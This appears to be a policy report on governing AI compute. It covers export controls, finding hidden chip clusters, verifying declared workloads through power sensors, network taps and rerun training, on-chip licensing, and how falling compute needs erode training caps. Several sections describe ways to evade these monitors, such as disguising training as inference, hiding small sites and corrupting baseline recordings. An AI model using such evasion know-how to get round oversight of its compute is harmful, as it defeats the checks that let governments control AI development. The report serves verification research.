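Nobody can observe how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without the controls. A ban on finished chips probably helps Huawei by removing its strongest competitor, while a ban on chipmaking machines and memory limits what Huawei can build. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the shortage of machines and memory currently matters far more than the reduced competition. This could change in the 2030s if Chinese companies learn to make their own machines and enough memory.

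Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. It has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, and its computers use 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which relies on satellite images, company disclosures and estimates of chip efficiency. Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Horinger has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and projects that it will remain far behind until at least 2028.

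Horinger is held back by Huawei's difficulty in obtaining more or better chips, not by a lack of electricity. The site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.25 for a cluster of actual H100s, but China has plenty of electricity and Huawei can pay for the extra power.

### A smaller share, reached later

The controls have held down China's share of the world's computing power, but they have not shut China out of advanced AI. Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in two weeks at full speed, or in seven weeks at 30% of full speed. The largest training runs of 2025 were bigger than that. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take Horinger about eight months at the lower speed. The site has enough chips for such a run, though Huawei's software might not be able to handle it and the site has other users. The 450,000 smuggled chips would add more than five times Horinger's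 capacity if each matched an H100.

China's total computing power can also grow a great deal while its share of the world's stays small. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028, but about as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world had at the start of 2026. A country that far behind could still run hundreds of millions of AI instances. The controls have so far delayed growth in the number of AI systems China can run by several years.

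Export controls have probably done little to reduce the number of AI systems worldwide. When packaging and memory limit production, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China usually goes to another buyer. Worldwide chip sales have kept growing fast while the controls have been in force. We can therefore learn more from the controls about deciding who gets chips than about limiting how many exist.

A cap on production would avoid some of the failures in the American record. Inspectors could count chips at a few plants, and a smuggler who diverted some of them would not raise the world total. If inspection failed, governments could halt production at those plants. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because there are so few plants. But the United States would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cooperate, and it would have to forgo chips that its own companies want to buy.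 China would also have to accept limits on its factories, or its output would keep growing outside the cap.

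## Can existing chips be found and their use checked?

A cap on production would not cover existing AI chips. To enforce a limit on training or on the number of running systems, inspectors would also have to know where those chips are and how they are being used. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden chips, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden.

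If governments track every new chip from the factory onwards, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins, because hidden sites can't get new chips afterwards. If that search fails, inspectors see only the chips that owners choose to show them. Yet the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding undeclared ones.

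Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. An agreement has to cover every group of chips large enough to violate it. As developers learn to reach a given capability with less compute, that size limit has to fall, and smaller sites are harder to find because they look like ordinary buildings. A lower limit doesn't make it harder to watch chips that inspectors already monitor, and the factories that make AI chips remain few and easy to spot.

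### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

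Inspectors can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of existing chips, or roughly 3 million, to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with access to sales records and informants could probably find many more.

Inspectors can also look for the sites themselves, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and almost all of that turns into heat. Its owner needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out in satellite images. Smaller sites do not:

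| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive |

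Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all of these. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use about as much electricity as a data centre of that size.

Most data centres can be detected down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. The evidence for that figure is thin. It relies on an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows that detection works at 10 megawatts, but not that it must fail below that. Intelligence agencies may already be able to detect smaller sites.

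If operators deliberately conceal their chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated. They also leave out consumer graphics chips and legal and political obstacles, which might stop inspectors before technical obstacles do.

People who work on AI projects may reveal what satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that large projects involve hundreds of people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Builders, electricians and suppliers also know about a data centre. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes quickly and cheaply, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that used a few carefully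 chosen staff. Small sites need fewer people, and AI systems that take over engineering work would reduce the number further.

### What could a hidden cluster do?

Suppose that a hidden site has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, and that a training run achieves 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

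The strictest of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The hidden site could do 30 times as much in those 90 days, and would pass the limit after three. Other proposals set their bans at 10^25 or 10^27, and the choice makes a large difference to how long a hidden site would need:

| Ban on training runs above | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
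|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A site with as few as 320 chips could break a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations in 90 days, so inspectors would have to find sites that small. Such a site draws about a third of a megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect. A ban at 10^27 operations is much easier to enforce, since only a very large hidden site could break it in a reasonable time. But it would permit training runs several times larger than 10^26 operations, which the largest runs probably passed in 2025.

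If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years and 100 in four, too few for satellites to detect.

Hidden sites matter much less for a limit on the number of AI systems. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power and can run a similarly small share of AI instances. Even the million or so untraced chips are only about 5% of the total. A government could tolerate missing that many chips if it wanted to halve the number of running systems, but not if it wanted to prevent one dangerous model, because a single hidden training run would be enough to produce it.

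### Measuring power and network traffic

At declared sites, inspectors would start from what the owner says the chips are doing. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that the declared work happened as described and was allowed, and that the chips did nothing else.

Electricity use gives some evidence about where chips are and what they are used for. Training and inference draw power in different patterns because only training changes the model's weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models in training and inference, along with 25 other kinds of computing. A classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen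 before.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the hardest one, depending on the model. Adding a further test raised that figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. Because the probe belongs to the inspector, the chip's owner can't falsify its readings through software, as they could with measurements the chip reports about itself.

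A classifier of this kind may fail on a disguise that its designers did not foresee. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead tested a monitor that records the current a chip draws during permitted work and flags anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference on an H200, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

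At one false alarm per chip every nine hours, a million chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. A more serious weakness is that the method depends on a complete, uncorrupted recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording causes constant false alarms, which make the fault obvious, but a corrupt one can cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but this exposes only some of these failures.

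Both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. A cheaper option is to put a single meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. Using a meter that takes two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

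Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding the rhythm defeated the method in short observations, escaping detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. All the power data came from a simulation, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at a real data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger the meter.

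Power readings reveal little about which model is running or what it is for. Network taps, which record data passing through a cable, could provide some of that information. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later ask for the data behind a fingerprint and examine it in a secure facility. This is meant to stop an owner from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the cluster through those cables. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

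### Do the numbers add up?

Inspectors could combine these measurements in what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They would estimate the total work the chips did, subtract the work the owner declared, and investigate if too much remained.

The result depends on how accurately inspectors can estimate the work done at a site. Suppose they regularly visit a known site with 100,000 chips and can measure its work to within 5%. That margin equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, or 16 times the strictest proposed limit.

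Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring declared chips does not get fundamentally harder as limits fall. This holds if inspectors can check each chip separately. But Baker and colleagues think that small margins of error may require a sensor or network tap for every chip, in which case governments would have to make and install millions of devices. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

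### Rerunning samples of declared work

Inspectors can check that an owner trained the declared model in the declared way by repeating part of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the most detailed plan. Chips would save copies of the weights in their memory at random moments and store a hash of each copy. The owner would keep a full record of the training run, including the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and regular checkpoints of the weights.

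Inspectors would pick some chips at random and ask for the training record behind each saved hash. They would then start from one checkpoint in that record, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the resulting weights with the recorded ones. The weights should match except for small differences caused by the hardware. Repeating a few segments takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. If the record is genuine, inspectors can also learn from it how much compute the run used and what data went into it.

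The comparison would take place on a "trusted cluster" that both sides had checked and that had no outside connections. Only the result would be released, so the owner would not have to hand over any secrets.

The number of chips inspectors must examine depends on what fraction of all chips took part in a forbidden run. If that fraction is q and inspectors pick s chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is (1 − q)^s. To reduce that chance to 10%, they need to examine about 2.3/q chips, so a run that uses fewer chips requires more inspections.

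Shavit calculated the workload for a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

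The number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's computing power and falls in proportion to the size of the run. The stock of 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 was half of what Shavit assumed. With a limit of 10^24, ten times lower, the same method would require about 1.2 million inspections a year and 1,200 inspectors. Governments could afford that, although the number would more than double each year if the stock of chips kept growing at its recent rate.

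Much of the plan does not exist yet. Today's chips do not save hashes of model weights for inspectors, and some older chips lack the security features to do so reliably. The test of training records also needs more work, because researchers have found that false records can pass early versions of it. Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem.

### Controls built into the chip

More directly, a meter on each chip could count and report the operations the chip performs. A licensing system could also require regular permission from a regulator for the chip to keep running at full speed. In one design, a chip would slow to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired.

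*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but engineers designed them to find faults, and they would not withstand tampering by a determined owner. A more secure proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each circuit could disable part of the chip. No working prototype of a secure on-chip meter exists.

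Security is the main difficulty, because the owner has the chip and can spend months studying it. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after production, and replacing the chips would be expensive. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

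Ansari argues that the chips would be secure enough if tampering cost most owners more than compliance and left traces inspectors could find. Even a state with excellent laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. A flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be worse, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

Licensing is also politically difficult, because whoever issues the licences can shut down other countries' data centres, and few governments would accept that from a rival. Some designs would require several governments to agree to a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

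### Which methods exist, and how long would the others take?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and more than twenty co-authors, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but probably could within a few years of serious effort. The paper deliberately considered a hard case, assuming that developers could train large models across many small data centres and that algorithms would improve quickly.

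One plan needs a neutral data centre that the participating states would build and guard together. A chip owner would first produce fingerprints of its data, code and weights, using either security features in the chips or new devices on the network. Later, the owner would send the original files to the neutral data centre, where a program would check them against the fingerprints and test whether the work followed the rules.

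| Method | State of development | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | None |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now, with uncertain results | Short |
| Power sensors and network taps | Single-chip experiments, simulations and designs | Perhaps several months to build and install, with focused effort |
| Rerunning declared training | Early test methods, not yet secure | No firm estimate |
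| Secure meters and licences in new chips | No working prototypes | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |

Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months for devices outside the chip seems optimistic for a worldwide system, which would have to cover millions of chips and satisfy governments that distrust each other. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of these solutions have not been built or tested.

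Ansari's timetable for new chips, taken from earlier research, adds up to five and a half to eight years. If work began at the end of 2026, these chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made before the change would provide only about 2% of it after four years. But they could still amount to many millions of H100-equivalents, more than enough for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would therefore need sensors outside the chip, or direct control over the older hardware, for as long as it worked.

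Most of these methods also focus on training. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as developers give models more computing time per task and keep adapting them after release. To limit the number of AI instances, inspectors would have to restrict how many chips are turned on or measure how much inference the chips do.

### Switching chips off

If inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is to turn the chips off and keep checking that they stay off. This avoids most of the technical problems, because a chip without power can't train or run a model. It works best if owners have moved their chips into a limited number of monitored buildings, where an operator can cut the electricity to all of them from a single point.

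Turning off chips limits both training and the number of AI instances that can run, and inspectors can confirm that the chips are off without seeing any code or data.

Turning chips off means everyone loses the useful work they were doing, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten see better monitoring as a way to make an agreement more acceptable. A country that left the agreement could also easily turn its chips back on. Destroying the chips would prevent that, but a government would be unlikely to agree unless it trusted that its rivals had no hidden chips.

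## Does a limit on training compute hold down capability?

Even if inspectors could enforce a limit on training compute by finding every chip and checking every training run, capability would still rise, because developers need less compute for a given capability every year. Suppose a ban allowed new models only a hundredth of the compute that a leading model takes today. They would probably take between one and six years to match that model, and capability would keep rising after that, though more slowly than without the ban.

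### What more compute buys

The case for a cap rests on scaling laws. Weng explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) that these are power laws, so every tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of a model's avoidable error. Developers can therefore use small experiments to forecast how well a much larger model will predict text.

What matters for policy is what a model can do, not its training error. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score. They then related the score to training compute:

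capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains by multiplying compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimate that k is 0.168 on average. Because the formula uses a logarithm, every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same 0.39 points. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. By this formula, a developer using only GPT-4's methods would have needed about 500 times GPT-4's compute to match GPT-5's score.

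Cutting training compute by a factor of 100 lowers a model's capability by 0.77 points. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, so the cut would put a new model about 17 months behind the frontier. It would set a rich developer back as much as a poor one, because neither could buy a larger training run.

Developers have relied heavily on compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that larger training runs had contributed more to improvements in language models over the previous decade than better algorithms had.

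### How fast the requirement falls

A fixed cap on training compute holds down capability less each year because algorithms and data keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that these improvements add about 0.3 points a year to capability at constant compute. Equivalently, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

Comparisons between individual models also show that newer ones can perform better with similar or less training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperforms the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute, though partly because it reasons for longer before it answers. Its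 training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have allowed it but not Qwen2.5-72B.

Estimates of the general rate vary widely, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* gives a range of threefold to 60-fold a year. The low end comes from Ho's 2024 study, which covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold, but one measures the price of running models rather than the compute used to train them.

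*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the high end of the estimates. Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each level of capability, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell 16-fold a year for the median level and 57-fold a year in a weighted average, with individual levels ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 200-fold.

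Part of the disagreement comes from limited data. Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Because k appears in an exponent, small differences in it matter a great deal. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly fall, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a 20-fold one. Scher's method has the opposite weakness, because one unusually inefficient or efficient model can determine the whole trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and took about a fifth of the compute. A line drawn through those two models would imply a yearly improvement of more than 200 million-fold.

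Anson Ho reviews all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess for training as a whole is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold, but Ho says the evidence is too poor to support any exact number.

The estimates also cover different models, since Scher counts those that learned from larger models through distillation, while Ho and colleagues leave them out of their main estimate. Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But somebody has to train the teacher first. Scher's faster rate is therefore the better guide to how soon an existing capability will fit under a cap. The slower rates are better for capabilities that no model has reached, because a cap would prevent anyone from training a larger teacher.

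### What Anthropic disclosed

Outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute was used to train a leading model, because developers keep the figure secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability in recent years, although compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

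This differs from Ho's 2024 finding that compute had mattered more. Both may be right, since they describe different periods, and a company can see its own training runs while Ho had to work from published data.

"Most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says that Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Mythos, may well have taken more than 10^26. According to the same discussion, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training, so any compute moved from pre-training to those stages would still be counted.

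The disclosure makes hidden data centres more worrying. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, which would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. The owner would also need methods as efficient as Anthropic's, which the company does not publish in full.

### How long would a cap last?

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of a each year, a short formula gives the time until that capability fits under a cap:

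years = ln(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ ln(a)

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute today exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of 100. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the capability will fit under the cap after 2.6 years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap at 10^25 FLOP | Cap at 10^24 FLOP | Cap at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
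| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Making a cap ten times stricter always adds the same delay, 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. The burden of enforcement grows much faster, because each step brings many more small sites and harmless projects under the ban.

How long a cap lasts also depends on how much compute the leading model took to train. If that model actually took 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, the 10^24 cap would last 1.9 years instead of 2.6. Governments that relied on public estimates of Claude's training compute would have overestimated how long their cap would last.

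The formula from Ho and colleagues also gives a rough estimate of later progress. Under a cap of 10^24, new models would start 0.77 points below the present frontier and gain 0.3 points a year, which would put them 0.7 points above it after five years. Without a cap, if the frontier kept moving at 0.55 points a year, developers would reach that level in about 16 months. On these figures, a cap would delay capability gains by several years, and the delay would grow for as long as the cap held, but capability would keep rising.

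Developers could also improve existing models without a large new training run by using better post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Ho's review cites an estimate that a single post-training innovation usually has the same effect as five to 30 times as much training compute. If a cap counted only the compute a developer added, the owner of a model trained before the cap could keep improving it. To prevent this, a cap would have to count all the compute used to develop a model, including compute used by someone else.

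### Would a cap slow research as well?

These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace under a cap. That may be wrong, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett looked at how much they have needed in the past.

Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips used. Nine took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took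 about 4 × 10^19 operations (FLOP) on a single machine with eight chips, which is 1/25,000 of a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under caps of different sizes, either on the total operations a research group could use or on the speed of its hardware. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s per group. Both limits are far stricter than a ban on single training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would let a company run as many smaller experiments as its chips could handle.

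The study may understate the compute that research needs. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, and so missed failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. The sample also leaves out secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google. But researchers had little reason to save compute in those years, and under a cap they would look for experiments that used less. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations used per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a tight cap on research compute would then slow progress more.

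A count of innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a few matter far more than the rest, and that their value depends on scale. They removed improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same error. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. The exception was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. In small experiments, transformers were about eight times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one.

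Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute levels of 2023 and found that the transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. On this view, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ones that produce larger gains as training runs grow. A cap would stop that growth. Ho calculates from the same results that efficiency at a fixed 10^23 FLOP improved only 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the 10^24 cap in the example would last 5.7 years.

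That figure is probably too optimistic. The experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates across about six orders of magnitude. It also leaves out post-training and most improvements in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the gains, and better data may help small models as well as large ones. Ho notes that capability kept rising in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on scale.

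Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that growth in scale inflates measured progress only slightly when companies measure it over short periods. If a company compares this year's methods with last year's, its training runs may have grown only threefold in between. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a measured gain of about 3.3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold once compute is held constant. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

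Some methods might not work on models below a certain size. Ho thinks that training a model to reason step by step would have been wasted on GPT-2, though it became very important for larger models. A cap low enough to rule out such methods would hold down capability much longer than the table suggests. But Qwen3-30B-A3B reasons step by step and took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, so a cap of 10^24 would be too high to keep reasoning models out of reach. Small models like it often learn from larger ones, though, and a developer without a larger model to copy from might not have reached the same level.

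### Lowering the threshold

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concluded that compute thresholds in their current form were shortsighted and likely to fail.

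The compute thresholds now in force trigger duties such as risk assessments rather than bans, but they become outdated in the same way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities. Ansari notes that the law lets officials change this threshold but sets no formula for changing it. One group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10^26 because ordinary models now use more compute than they did when legislators chose the threshold.

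Anthropic wants a lower threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some highly capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI speeds up research, not only at the size of a training run.

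A reporting threshold can fall a long way before it causes serious trouble, because a company above it only has more paperwork. Lowering the threshold for a ban would cause trouble sooner. When the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, governments would have to lower the ban's threshold sixfold a year to keep capability from rising. Breaking a ban at 10^24 FLOP within 90 days takes 320 H100s. It would take 53 after one year of these cuts, nine after two, and one or two after three.

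No inspection system described so far could find sites that small. Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible eventually if algorithms keep improving, for example once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Distributed training, which joins chips at separate sites, would make that happen sooner.

### Restricting the research

The other response is to slow the research that makes caps obsolete. Barnett thinks governments would need at least some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. The plan in *The Closing Window* would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or improves distributed training, ideally without restricting work on narrow and harmless applications.

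To enforce this, governments would keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier today, so other countries might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments would also have to convince each other that they had no secret programmes, and a state that won't let inspectors into its military data centres is unlikely to show them its classified research.

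Forbidden research would be hard to define. If Millidge is right about data, the rules would have to cover companies that write and label training examples as well as people who design algorithms. Two of these companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, had revenues of around $1 billion each in 2025. Many improvements can also be tested with little compute, as Barnett's catalogue shows, so a restriction on large experiments would miss them. Inspectors would have to judge what people were working on and why.

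Automated research would make all of this much harder. A government can interview a few thousand scientists, but the owner of AI systems that do the same work could run as many copies as its chips allow, without having to hire them or persuade them to keep secrets. The copies could improve algorithms without any training run above the cap. To stop them, inspectors would have to monitor what finished models are doing, which Barnett considers far more difficult than monitoring training.

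Automating AI research could also make the compute needed for a given capability fall faster. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of training, better AI systems will find improvements faster than new improvements become harder to find, and progress will accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. Ho finds the evidence consistent with either possibility but leans against a runaway acceleration, because researchers may need larger training runs to benefit from new methods. Ho still gives about a 15% chance to a roughly 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. At that rate, a cap set at a hundredth of the compute used at the frontier would hold capability below that frontier for less than five months.

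McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their compute. Governments could use these figures to notice if restrictions on human researchers were losing their effect.

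## How much depends on how AI systems are built?

Limits on training compute suit the way developers build leading AI systems today, with one very large training run in one place and inference afterwards that takes much less compute. Barnett says such a limit works only if training an advanced model requires a cluster large enough for inspectors to monitor, and if models trained below the limit are not dangerous. New ways of building AI could make either condition false. They would affect a limit on the number of chips less, because every AI system needs hardware to run on.

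### Training across many sites

Chips that train a model together have to keep its weights synchronised. In the standard method, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and uses its share of the data to calculate how the weights should change. All the groups then average their changes before any takes the next step. Data centres have links of hundreds of gigabits per second, while a home internet connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

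DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes these exchanges rare. Every site starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for up to several hundred steps without contacting the others. It then reports how far its weights have moved:

change at one site = weights at the last exchange − weights now

The system averages these changes, uses the average to update the shared weights, and sends every site the new version. Sites that exchange changes every 500 steps instead of every step communicate 500 times less often, and the method's inventors found only a small loss in performance. Later versions send the model in pieces while training continues and round the numbers to shorten them.

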